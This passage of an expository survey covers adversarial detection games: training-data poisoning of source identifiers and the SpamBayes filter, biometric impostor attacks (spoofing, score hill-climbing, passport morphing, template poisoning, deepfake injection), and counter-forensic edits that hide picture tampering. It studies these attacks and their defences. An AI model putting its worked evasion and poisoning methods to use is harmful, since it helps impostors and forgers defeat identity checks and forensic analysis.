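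Barni and Tondi later proved that the security margin nevertheless stays the same. Like the divergence, h is zero only when the frequencies match, so both acceptance ranges narrow to exactly 70% ones as λ tends to zero. The fair coin's output therefore still needs a distortion of 0.2 to be accepted.

Errors shrink more slowly when the defender has training data instead of a known source. If the attacker may alter a tenth of the symbols and the two sequences are equally long, the best miss exponent is about 0.016, compared with 0.029 for a known source, so the defender needs roughly twice as much data to get the same protection. With a known source, a miss requires the coin to produce 60% ones by chance. With training data, a miss can occur if the training sequence happens to have 65% ones and the coin produces 55%, and these two smaller deviations are more likely to occur together than the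 single larger one is to occur alone.

Keeping the training data secret doesn't change which sources the defender can tell apart. An attacker with a separate sample has to estimate the acceptance range, but the attacker's and defender's samples both approach the true frequencies as they grow, so the attacker can eventually disguise the same sources. Secrecy can only make misses rarer for sources the attacker couldn't disguise anyway.

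### Adding fake samples

In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, Barni and Tondi (2017) let the attacker tamper with the training sequence as well. In the first version of the game, the attacker shuffles in fake samples, which make up a fraction α of the resulting sequence. The defender knows α but not which samples are fake.

This corruption happens whether or not the test sequence is innocent, so it can cause false alarms as well as misses. To respect the cap, the defender must allow for everything the attacker might have added. The defender's best strategy is to consider every way of discarding a fraction α of the training samples, pick the one that makes the rest look most like the test sequence, and then apply the generalised likelihood-ratio test. For long sequences this strategy is dominant, and it doesn't depend on the attacker's source.

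In the paper's example, one source emits 70% ones and the other 30%. If the first is the innocent source, a training sequence of 1,000 genuine samples has about 700 ones and 300 zeros. An attacker who can't alter the test sequence can still add 400 zeros to the training sequence, which makes 700 of each. The defender knows that 400 of the 1,400 samples are fake. If the fakes are zeros, the innocent source emits 70% ones, and if they are ones, it emits 30%. Nothing in the training sequence favours either explanation, so the defender has to accept test sequences from both sources.

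The fakes make up 400/1,400, or 28.6%, of the training data. Barni and Tondi call this the blinding corruption level, the smallest share of fakes that makes it impossible to distinguish the two sources reliably. For fakes that the attacker adds, it is

α_b = S / (1 + S)

where S is the total amount by which one source's probabilities exceed the other's, here 0.4. S is at most 1, so the attacker never needs more than half of the training data. To hide a fair coin from a defender who is looking for 70% ones, S is 0.2 and the attacker needs one sample in six.

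With a smaller share of fakes, the attacker also has to alter the test sequence, but by less than without fakes. Suppose 10% of the training samples in the paper's example are fake. By making them all zeros, the attacker lowers the share of ones in the training sequence from 70% to 63%. The defender has to allow for the possibility that the fakes are ones, and removing those would lower the share to 58.9%. The attacker then only needs to raise the share of ones in the test sequence from 30% to 58.9%, so the security margin drops from 0.4 to 0.289. The fakes account for 0.07 of that drop and the defender's caution for about 0.04.

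### Replacing genuine samples

An attacker who can overwrite training samples needs fewer fakes. In the example, the attacker turns 200 of the 700 ones into zeros, which leaves 500 of each. The defender can't tell whether 200 ones became zeros or 200 zeros became ones, so the blinding level is only 20%. In general it is S/2. (The paper prints 0.1 for this example, but its general formula gives 0.2.)

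Here, even if the defender found and discarded every fake, the remaining 800 samples would contain 500 ones, or 62.5% instead of 70%, because the attacker chose which genuine samples to destroy. The defender's best rule therefore has to account for samples the attacker may have removed as well as added.

These are the security margins for the sources with 70% and 30% ones:

| Share of corrupted training data | Margin if the attacker adds samples | Margin if the attacker replaces samples |
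|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 28.6% | 0 | 0 |

If two sources are very similar, an attacker who replaces samples needs only about half the share of fakes that an attacker who adds samples needs. If the sources have no symbols in common, either attacker has to corrupt half of the data.

An attacker who knows the source of the sequence to be disguised can choose the fakes for the training data before seeing the sequence itself, because a long sequence will have nearly the same frequencies as its source. The defender, however, needs to know α, or at least an upper limit on it, and it isn't obvious where an analyst would get that number.

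### Altering innocent sequences too

Tondi and colleagues again assume uncorrupted knowledge of the sources, but their "fully active" attacker can alter innocent test sequences as well. Such an attacker might swap camera fingerprints, or remove the watermark from one video and insert a false one in another. In network security, an attacker can overwhelm an intrusion detector with synthetic traffic. The attacker may distort innocent sequences by up to L₀ per symbol on average, and sequences from the attacker's own source by up to L₁.

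Both error rates now depend on the attack, so the defender needs a new way to balance them. In the Neyman-Pearson version of the game, the defender keeps the exponential cap on false alarms and requires it to hold even under the worst attack on innocent sequences. The payoff is still the probability of a miss. The defender's best rule is to accept a sequence as innocent if the attacker could have produced it, within the limit L₀, from any original whose divergence from the innocent source is small enough.

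If the innocent source emits 70% ones and L₀ is 0.05, the defender has to accept at least everything from 65% to 75% ones, however small λ is. The defender needs this wider range even if the attacker leaves innocent sequences alone, because the cap on false alarms has to hold whatever the attacker does. To pass off a fair-coin sequence as innocent, the attacker then has to change only 15% of its symbols instead of 20%.

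The Bayesian version has no cap. The defender instead minimises

probability of a miss + e^(an) × probability of a false alarm

If a is zero, the two errors count equally, and if it is positive, false alarms count exponentially more. The defender considers two explanations for each sequence. Either it came from the innocent source and the attacker changed it by at most L₀, or it came from the attacker's source and the attacker changed it by at most L₁. For each explanation, the defender finds the smallest divergence between the source and any original sequence within the limit. The defender flags the sequence if the divergence for the innocent source exceeds the other by more than a.

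This rule needs the probabilities of both sources, while the Neyman-Pearson rule needs only those of the innocent one. It is also not a dominant strategy, because it is the best response to one particular attack. But that attack is dominant, so the defender can expect a rational attacker to use it.

### One attack for every detector

The dominant attack is the one from the known-source game that picks at random among all the permitted ways of redistributing the symbols. In terms of error exponents, no other attack does better against any detector that uses only symbol frequencies, whatever the two sources are. If L₀ and L₁ are equal, the attacker doesn't need to know whether a given sequence is innocent.

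Shuffling the positions of an attack's changes does not affect such a detector, so even the best attack is a choice among the same ways of redistributing the symbols. With two symbols and a sequence of length n, there are at most (n + 1)² such ways, so the random attack succeeds at least 1/(n + 1)² times as often as the best one.

For a sequence of 500 ones and 500 zeros and a limit of 100 changes, there are 5,151 ways to divide the changes between the zeros and the ones. Only one turns 100 zeros into ones and leaves the existing ones unchanged. An attacker who knows that the innocent source emits more ones would choose that division. The random attack is more useful to a defender who wants to calculate the worst case than to a forger.

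### When the sources can meet in the middle

In both versions of the game, the attacker wins if some third distribution is within earth mover distance L₀ of the innocent source and L₁ of the attacker's. The sources then can't be told apart, because all sequences can end up with the same frequencies.

The condition is simpler if the distortion measure is a metric, which means, among other things, that changing one symbol directly into another never causes more distortion than going by way of a third. The attacker then wins if the earth mover distance between the two sources is at most L₀ + L₁. For example, if the sources emit 70% and 50% ones, an attacker who may change a tenth of the symbols in every sequence can bring both to 60%. Only the sum of the limits matters, so this attacker is as strong as one who may change a fifth of the symbols, but only on the attacker's own side.

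Squared distance is not a metric, and using it to measure distortion greatly reduces the distortion needed when an attacker can alter both sides. Suppose every pixel has brightness 0 in innocent pictures and 10 in the attacker's. Changing one set to match the other takes a mean squared change of 100, while changing both to brightness 5 takes only 25 on each side.

How realistic this attacker is depends on the application. A forger who wants to discredit a photographer can alter one or two genuine pictures, but could hardly alter every genuine picture the analyst will examine. The analyst can't tell which pictures the forger altered, though, so has to use the wider acceptance range for all of them to keep the guarantee.

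### Poisoning SpamBayes

A spammer can't edit other people's legitimate email but may be able to train a filter to flag it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. An attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

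Mason (2008) summarised the method in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. The attacker sends spam that contains huge dictionaries, and once the filter has trained on it, the filter flags more legitimate mail. The attacker wants these messages in the spam pile, where they would normally go anyway, whereas the spammer in the toy example of poisoning at the start had to slip messages into the innocent pile.

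An invented example shows how so few messages can do so much damage. A naive Bayes filter trains on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and 100 of the spam messages come from the attacker. The word "seminar" appears in 20 legitimate messages and one ordinary spam message, so without the attack it would be about 20 times as common in legitimate mail. But all 100 of the attacker's messages contain it too, which brings the spam count to 101, so the filter treats the word as about five times as common in spam. The same happens to thousands of other words that were previously signs of a legitimate message. The relative frequencies of very common words hardly change, because most messages of both kinds already contained them.

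The 1% is far below the blinding levels of 16.7% and 28.6% in the binary examples, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because each training sample in the game is one symbol, while a message containing a dictionary is evidence about every word in it. In the invented example, the attacker sent only 1% of the messages but 99% of the spam containing "seminar".

The defenders also differ. Barni and Tondi's defender expects corruption and keeps false alarms under the cap, so the attack causes misses, whereas SpamBayes trusted its training mail and produced false alarms. A more cautious filter could assume that up to 100 spam messages are fake and ignore the first 100 appearances of each word in spam. "Seminar" would then look innocent again, but so would the name of a new pill that appears in 80 genuine spam messages and no legitimate ones, and the filter would miss more spam.

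False alarms can serve a spammer just as well. If a filter keeps blocking email that users want, they will probably search the spam folder or switch the filter off, and will see the advertisements either way.

Nelson and colleagues also showed that an attacker can stop a victim from receiving one specific message. A company might send a customer spam full of the words it expects in a competitor's bid, so that the customer's filter learns to block the bid. The attacker needs some knowledge of the message, but the attack leaves the rest of the victim's mail largely alone, so the victim has less reason to suspect anything.

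One of the defences in the paper is RONI ("reject on negative impact"). The defender trains the filter with and without a particular message, tests both versions on mail with known labels, and leaves the message out if it makes the filter noticeably worse. A message that contains a whole dictionary should do enough harm to stand out. A message aimed at a single future email may pass, because that email isn't in the mail used for the test. Mason suggested that SpamBayes might adopt RONI against the less targeted form of the attack. In *interesting paper*, a reply on the same list, Van Gasse (2008) reported already doing something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand.

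## Biometric verification against impostors

A biometric verifier also learns from training data, though often only a passport photograph or a few presses of a finger. Anyone who later claims the enrolled person's identity has to match the stored record, so an impostor can either present a fake to the sensor or tamper with the record.

### From the sensor to the decision

When a user enrols, the verifier extracts features from a sample, such as the positions of ridge endings in a fingerprint, and stores them as a template. When someone later claims that identity and presents a finger or face, the verifier extracts the same kind of features and scores how closely they match the template. It accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold and rejects them otherwise, whereas a spam filter flags messages with high scores.

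Impostors can interfere at almost any stage:

| Stage | What the impostor does | Name of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Gets a blended photo of two people onto an identity document | Morphing |
| Sensor | Presents a photo, a mask or a moulded fingerprint | Presentation attack, or spoofing |
| Between sensor and software | Replaces the camera's output with a prepared image or video | Injection attack |
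| Matcher | Uses the scores it returns to improve a fake | Hill-climbing |
| Stored template | Changes it, or feeds samples to a system that updates it | Template poisoning |

Many verifiers also run a liveness check to distinguish a living person from a fake. A passive check only examines the recording, while an active one requires the user to do something, such as turn their head.

### Impostors who prepare

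A zero-effort impostor claims someone else's identity but presents their own face or finger. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of these impostors that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine users it rejects. The corresponding rates for the matcher alone, which exclude failures to capture a usable sample, are the false match rate and the false non-match rate.

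The false acceptance rate (FAR) doesn't cover impostors who present a fake biometric trait. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) measure these impostors with a separate rate, the spoof false acceptance rate (SFAR). They also use a weighted average of the FAR and SFAR, called the global false acceptance rate. If the FAR is 0.01%, the SFAR is 20%, and one impostor in a hundred uses a fake, the global rate is 0.21%, about 21 times the FAR. The false rejection rate (FRR) stays the same because the fakes don't affect genuine users.

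Liveness checks have their own two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the check classifies as living people, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of living people it classifies as fakes. A fake has to pass both the liveness check and the matcher. If the APCER is 2%, 80% of fakes would pass the matcher, and the two errors are independent, then 1.6% of fakes pass both.

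An impostor can also choose a victim who looks similar, which requires making nothing. In its Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median system falsely matched impostors from the victim's demographic group 11 times as often, and only seven systems kept this error acceptably low. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%. A FAR measured on random pairs of people therefore understates the risk even from an attacker with no equipment.

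### Climbing the match score

If the verifier shows the match score, an impostor can mount a hill-climbing attack by starting with any sample, changing it slightly, and keeping the changes that raise the score.

In an invented example, a matcher measures two features, each a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is 100 minus the sum of the squared differences from the template, and the threshold is 95. The template is (7, 3), but the impostor doesn't know this and starts at (2, 8).

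| Try | Sample | Score | What the impostor does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 8) | 50 | Raises the first feature |
| 2 | (3, 8) | 59 | Keeps the change and raises the second |
| 3 | (3, 9) | 48 | Undoes that and lowers the second instead |
| 4 | (3, 7) | 68 | Continues in the same two directions |
| 5 | (4, 7) | 75 | |
| 6 | (4, 6) | 82 | |
| 7 | (5, 6) | 87 | |
| 8 | (5, 5) | 92 | |
| 9 | (6, 5) | 95 | Gets in |

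With 20 such features there are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible samples, but an impostor who adjusts one feature at a time needs at most 201 tries to find the template exactly. Real matchers are less regular, and the impostor has to alter an image rather than the features themselves, so real attacks take longer.

Each of the impostor's attempts is roughly a best response to the previous score. The verifier doesn't change its strategy in response, so only the impostor moves in this game.

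Pirates use a similar method, the sensitivity attack, on watermark detectors, which usually output only yes or no. The pirate starts with a marked copy and one too damaged for the detector to find the mark, then learns how much each pixel affects the result, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer finds the weights of a linear filter.

Hiding the score protects a biometric verifier better than it protects a spam filter or a watermark detector. The spammer and the pirate both start with one input on each side of the decision boundary, but an impostor usually has only rejected samples and can't tell from refusals alone which changes would bring a sample closer to acceptance. With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the impostor would have to try about 10,000 other people's faces to find one that passes, and finding it would already complete the attack.

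Showing a rounded score is a weaker defence. Suppose the verifier in the example rounds scores down to a multiple of ten. The impostor no longer sees the first improvement, from 50 to 59. But a step in the wrong direction lowers the true score from 50 to 39 and the displayed score from 50 to 30, so the impostor learns to go the other way. This works because 50 is the lowest score that rounds down to 50, and an impostor can reach such a point by deliberately making a sample worse. Andy Adler, a Canadian engineer, used this idea in 2004 to reconstruct face images from rounded scores.

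A limit of five tries per account would stop the 201-try climb. It does less against an attacker who will accept any account. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five tries on each of 10,000 accounts would get into about five of them. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker who has a photograph of the victim and a similar matcher, and so can do the climbing offline.

### Two traits instead of one

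A multimodal system checks more than one trait, such as a face and a fingerprint. Suppose each of two matchers wrongly accepts 1% of zero-effort impostors, independently of the other, and a fake fools the matcher it targets 80% of the time.

| Rule | No fakes | One fake | Two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both matchers must accept | 0.01% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Either matcher may accept | 1.99% | 80.2% | 96% |

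Requiring both traits to match is much safer than accepting either, but a single fake still makes the system 80 times easier to enter. Accepting either is less secure than using one matcher, because the impostor can choose which trait to fake, but it is more convenient for genuine users. If each matcher wrongly rejects 2% of them, requiring both rejects almost 4% and accepting either rejects only 0.04%.

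Many systems combine the scores instead of the decisions, for instance by adding them. A very good fake of one trait can then make up for a poor match on the other. As Biggio and colleagues recount, Rodrigues and colleagues showed that faking one trait could be enough to defeat such systems. They simulated the fakes by drawing their scores from those of genuine users, which assumes that a fake scores exactly as the real trait would. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) recommends the same shortcut to designers who want to test a multimodal system before deploying it.

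Biggio and colleagues checked the assumption against real fakes. The scores of fakes always fell between those of zero-effort impostors and those of genuine users, and the paper models them as

fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

where α varies at random from one attempt to the next. An average α of 0 means that the fake is no better than no effort, and 1 means that it is a perfect copy.

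| Fake | Average α |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints in alginate, and an early set in silicone | 0.08 |
| Fingerprints in gelatin | 0.23 |
| Fingerprints in latex, and a later set in silicone | 0.40 |
| Face masks, and photos taken without the victim's cooperation | 0.38 |
| Printed photos taken with cooperation | 0.78 |
| A second set of photos taken with cooperation | 0.91 |

The assumption that fakes are perfect copies was far too pessimistic for fingerprints, even though the victims had helped by pressing their fingers into the moulds, but it was nearly right for good photographs. The assumption may be more accurate today, since an impostor who injects a clean video of the victim presumably gets scores close to the victim's own.

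The average depended mainly on how the attacker made the fake and hardly at all on the sensor or the matcher. A designer can therefore simulate latex fingerprints on a new system without making real ones.

### Fusion rules against real fakes

Biggio and colleagues then tested ten ways of combining scores against fakes that had played no part in building the model. The fingerprint fakes used materials such as Playdoh and gelatin, and the face fakes were bent photos, photos with holes cut for the eyes, and videos on a mobile screen. The researchers paired faces and fingerprints from different people at random, set every threshold to reject 2% of genuine users, and averaged over 25 runs. The impostor faked one trait at a time. These are the shares of impostors accepted under six of the rules:

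| Rule for combining the scores | Zero effort | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Lower of the two scores | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, designed for perfect copies | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| SVM, trained on simulated fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

The rule designed for perfect copies did worse than the ordinary likelihood ratio in every column, so the pessimistic assumption made the system less secure in this case.

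Using the lower of the two scores means that both matchers must accept. This looked safe in the invented example, where each matcher kept its own 1% error rate. Here the rule may reject only 2% of genuine users in total, so both matchers have to be more lenient, and an impostor with a faked fingerprint can be accepted with a fairly low face score.

To rank the rules, Biggio and colleagues assumed that half of all impostors fake neither trait, a quarter fake a fingerprint and a quarter fake a face. Under this assumption, the product rule had the lowest average impostor success rate, at 7.1%, compared with 9.3% for the SVM. But an impostor who knows the rule will fake whichever trait works better. Faking a fingerprint succeeds 23.4% of the time against the product rule, while faking a face succeeds 19.1% of the time against the SVM. In a Stackelberg game, the defender should therefore choose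 the SVM.

The equilibrium is mixed, as in the game of text and images. If the verifier uses the product rule for a random 6% of attempts and the SVM for the rest, each fake succeeds 18.2% of the time, and adding the other eight rules wouldn't lower that rate. The gain from randomising is again under one percentage point, much smaller than the noise in the data, since the SVM's result against fake faces had a standard deviation of almost 30 points between runs. The calculation also treats the two fakes as equally easy to make, although finding a photograph takes far less work than moulding a finger.

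### One photograph for two people

Some countries let passport applicants supply their own photographs. Two people can then blend their faces into one picture, and one of them can use it to get a genuine passport that both can travel on.

Suppose a verifier reduces each face to a single number and accepts anyone within 4 of the template. Two people at 0 and 7 can't use each other's passports, but a morph of their photographs at 3.5 matches both. Morphing moves the template halfway from one face to the other, as in the games where the attacker can alter both sides. Narrowing the limit to 3 would stop this morph, but would also reject travellers whose faces have changed by more than 3 since the photograph.

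Leading face matchers miss far fewer genuine users than they did seven years ago but are hardly any less vulnerable to morphs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports these results from NIST's regular tests, which its researcher Mei Ngan presented at a European workshop in 2026. The vulnerability presumably persists because a matcher that recognises someone from a poor or old photograph also recognises that person's half of a morph. Ngan hopes that work on telling twins apart will help, since it would force matchers to separate similar faces more widely.

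The alternative is a separate morph detector, and Ngan and Grother (2025) describe two kinds in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the iris or nostrils. They can work well on morphs made with software they were trained on, but are often very poor on morphs from other software. Differential detectors compare the suspect photo with a trusted one, such as one taken at a border gate, and look for signs of a second identity. Their accuracy varies much less across morphing methods.

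An attacker can easily switch to new morphing software, much as a spammer rewords a message. But hiding the second person would make the morph useless, because it has to match both people. It is therefore unsurprising that the differential detectors work better against new software.

Morph detection has improved a lot since 2020. In July of that year, Ngan, Grother and colleagues reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own method. By 2026, one of the leading differential detectors missed about 28% of morphs at the same false alarm rate.

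Whether 72% is good enough depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. If a passport office receives 10,000 photographs a day and 10 are morphs, a detector with these error rates flags about 7 morphs and 100 genuine photos. If only one is a morph, staff have to examine about 140 flagged photos for each morph they find. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, last updated in January 2026, ranks detectors at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30 genuine photos flagged a day in this example. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

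Differential detectors also need that second, trusted photograph. A border gate can take one, but an office that handles applications by post can't, so the better kind of detector often can't be used until after the passport has been issued. At the gate, each false alarm delays a traveller. Ngan and Grother mention that an agency could compensate by making the face matcher slightly less strict, at the risk of accepting more ordinary impostors. They regard trusted capture as a much stronger remedy, because an applicant can't submit a morph if officials take the photograph themselves.

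### Templates that update themselves

Faces age, so some verifiers update the template with samples they have accepted. *Biometric Backdoors*, a 2019 paper on face recognition, distinguishes supervised updating, which needs extra proof of identity, from unsupervised updating, which doesn't. It gives Windows Hello as an example of supervised updating, because users must first enter a PIN or password.

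Without that check, an impostor can turn a template into something like a morph. Suppose the same two people are at 0 and 7, the limit is again 4, and the verifier moves the template a quarter of the way towards each sample it accepts. The template starts at the victim's position, 0. The impostor presents a fake at 4, the furthest the verifier will accept, and the template moves to 1. Fakes at 5 and 6 then move it to 2 and 3. The impostor's own face is now within the limit and passes without a disguise. The victim's face still passes too, so the victim has no reason to suspect anything.

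The impostor in this example knows where the template is, but the attacker in the paper does not. That attacker knows the face recognition network and the updating policy, and uses data from other people to make up for not knowing the victim's template. The attack succeeded on face recognition systems in use at the time.

The paper also proposes a way to detect poisoned updates without flagging legitimate ones. In the example, all three fakes push the template in the same direction, which changes in lighting, glasses and haircuts presumably don't, so a defender could look for that pattern. An impostor who knew about this check could take smaller or less regular steps, but would then need more fakes to be accepted, and each one could fail the liveness check.

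### Fakes at the sensor

Most public evidence on liveness checks concerns faces. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers. Many developers' algorithms could detect printed photos, replayed videos and flexible silicone masks, but some other kinds of fake produced high error rates in every algorithm. NIST used only publicly known types of fake and ran the algorithms on stored images, so no attacker could adjust a fake after seeing it fail.

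DHS's earlier demonstration tested complete systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that for printed photos and screens, the median error rate was 2% and the worst was 88%. Genuine users had more trouble with the active systems. The median active system accepted 85% of them, and the error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 but 20% for older people.

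The later rally tested six active and 12 passive systems, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for three of the best:

| System | Type | Fakes accepted (APCER) | Genuine users refused (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Anonymous | Active | 0% | About 6% |

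Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the rally's minimum standard for stopping fakes. Most of the others were convenient for genuine users but let too many fakes through.

If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, an impostor with ten attempts would get past the liveness check at least once about 16% of the time. Attempts with the same mask probably succeed or fail together, which is worse for the defender if the impostor can try several masks and keep the one that works.

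Commercial certificates usually report no errors. Testing laboratories follow the standard ISO/IEC 30107, and iBeta's *Transmit Security PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) describes a test at the first of three levels. The tester made up to 150 attempts with each kind of fake, alternating three fake attempts with one by a genuine user, and stopped after eight hours if necessary. None of the 900 attempts fooled the system, so its APCER was 0%.

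A system that accepts 2% of a certain kind of fake would still have about a one in twenty chance of rejecting all 150 independent attempts. A more serious limitation is that the test allows the attacker only eight hours, so it doesn't cover a criminal who spends a month on one wealthy victim. The two higher levels exist for that reason.

### Fakes that skip the sensor

In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera, for example by installing software that poses as the phone's camera and plays a deepfake, a synthetic video of the victim's face. The liveness check then has no paper edge or screen glare to detect. The impostor also controls every pixel exactly, which makes hill-climbing and other small, calculated changes much more practical than they are with a printed photograph.

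Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* distinguishes the injection method, such as a false camera, from the instrument, such as a deepfake. Defenders can look for either, and Allgrove, the article's expert, recommends looking for both. Some defences against the instrument are also used in ordinary liveness checks.

Standards for detecting injection attacks are several years behind those for presentation attacks. Europe has a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, whose latest edition is listed by the Swedish standards body SIS as *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). It leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107, so a product can comply with it without being tested against masks. The international counterpart, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in mid-2026. The laboratory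 iBeta already tests against the European specification, at up to three levels, and Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected date for the ISO standard.

Early results are limited. In October 2026, Burt (2026) reported in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that Idemia's detector had stopped every attack in a laboratory assessment, which covered one product and one laboratory's attacks. A month earlier, DHS had said it would extend its own tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, as Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. RIVR's published error rates predate that change and may not apply to deepfakes. NIST has added morphs from two diffusion models, the kind of generator behind many AI images. Single-image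 detectors still struggle with morphing methods they haven't seen.

Cloned voices raise the same problem more directly, because a bank that verifies a customer by telephone doesn't control the microphone, and a caller can feed synthetic speech straight into the line. The distinction between presentation and injection nearly disappears. The face tests above don't measure any of this. The main public benchmark for voices is the ASVspoof series of challenges, which began in 2015. Its fifth edition, in 2024, allowed for at least one response by attackers to the detectors, by including synthetic speech that the organisers had altered specifically to fool them.

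### Where there is a game model and where there isn't

The theory of probing developed by Lowd and Meek and by Nelson and colleagues applies to a verifier once the impostor has an accepted sample. It gives the number of further queries the impostor would need to find a cheaper or more convenient fake. The elements needed to model fusion as a game are available, but Biggio and colleagues fixed the mix of attacks in advance instead of letting the impostor choose.

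Liveness and injection tests are even less like a game. The laboratory prepares a list of fakes, the vendor submits a detector, and neither responds to the other during the test. The model by Dritsoula and colleagues might suit these checks, because a fake that matches the victim better brings a higher reward and a locked account is a penalty for getting caught. To use the model, a bank would need to know how much each kind of fake costs to make and how often impostors try it. Public tests measure neither, and their closest equivalent to an attacker's budget is the eight-hour limit.

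Morphing fits the distortion-limited games better than other biometric attacks do, because the maker of a morph starts from two photographs and can't stray far from either. But calculating the security margin between two people requires a good statistical model of faces, and there isn't one.

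## Multimedia forensics against forgers

Photographs are as hard to model statistically as faces. A forensic analyst still has to decide which camera took a picture, whether someone edited it, or whether a camera took it at all. A forger's efforts to mislead the analyst are called counter-forensics. *Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012) compares them to codebreaking, which shows cryptographers where their ciphers are weak.

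### Measuring how well a forgery is hidden

*Media Forensics* (2016) describes the analyst's problem as a test between two hypotheses. Under H0, the picture follows the probability distribution of authentic media, and under H1 it doesn't. In source identification, H0 is that a particular camera took the picture. The forger alters a picture so that the analyst misclassifies it, but must not change what it appears to show.

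Böhme and Kirchner measure how well an attack hides its traces with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, taken over whole pictures instead of symbol frequencies. The divergence measures how far the distribution of the pictures the forger wants to imitate is from the distribution of the forgeries after the attack. They call an attack ε-reliable if the divergence is at most ε bits. At zero, forgeries and authentic pictures are statistically identical, and no test does better than guessing. A small divergence also limits every test. At 0.1 bits, an analyst who allows 1% false alarms will miss at least 90% of the forgeries, and at 1 bit, at least 47%.

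The measure doesn't depend on which detector the analyst uses. Barni and Tondi therefore see it as an implicit first step towards a game, although Böhme and Kirchner don't mention one.

Nobody can calculate this divergence for real pictures. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms, and good forgeries take so long to make by hand that large samples don't exist. Analysts therefore reduce each picture to a few measurements. A forger who knows which measurements they use can repair only those, which works until the analysts find better ones.

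Whether a picture counts as authentic also depends on the context. Böhme and Kirchner imagine a judge in a traffic case who accepts compressed photographs because someone e-mailed them to an insurer. If that person claimed they were the camera's original files, the same compression traces would be grounds for suspicion. Forgers can exploit this tolerance by shrinking and recompressing a picture, which destroys many faint traces and looks like ordinary handling, but they can then no longer pass the picture off as an original.

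### Covering up an edit

More careful forgers repair one trace at a time. Suppose someone raises a picture's contrast by multiplying every brightness value by 1.2 and rounding. A value of 2 stays at 2 and a value of 3 becomes 4, so no pixel in the result has the value 3. Gaps like this one reveal the edit, as do peaks where two old values become the same new value. A forger can avoid both by adding a little random noise before rounding.

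Böhme and Kirchner report a test on 693 pictures of whether added noise can hide contrast changes from a detector. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught every contrast change made without the noise. With the noise added and the false alarm rate set at 5%, it caught none.

JPEG compression leaves gaps too. It converts each 8-by-8 block of pixels into 64 frequency coefficients and rounds each one to a multiple of some step. If the step is 10, the decompressed picture has many coefficients near 0, 10 and 20, and few in between. To hide the gaps, the forger spreads the coefficients out to follow the smooth curve typical of uncompressed pictures. A standard estimator then recognised the earlier compression in only 4% of pictures saved at quality 90 and 18% of those saved at quality 50.

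These repairs fool the detectors they were built for, but later work found flaws in the JPEG repair. *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, by Barni, Stamm and Tondi, describes how analysts detected disguised contrast changes by looking at pairs of pixels instead of single ones. It also points out that most such detectors are designed for a known attack, on the assumption that the forger will keep using it.

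### A camera's noise pattern

The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in how strongly they respond to light, because manufacturing is imperfect. The resulting pattern appears in every picture the camera takes. Engineers call it photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU, and use it as the camera's fingerprint.

To extract it, the analyst first runs a noise-removing filter F over a picture I and keeps what the filter takes out, W = I − F(I). This residual contains the fingerprint K, multiplied by the brightness of the picture, and a lot of unrelated noise. The analyst then combines the residuals of N pictures from the same camera:

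K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

Suppose a pixel responds 1% too strongly. At a brightness of 100, this adds 1 to its value in every picture, while the unrelated noise is typically about 5 and differs each time. Over 100 equally bright pictures, the noise averages out to about 0.5, and the pattern becomes visible.

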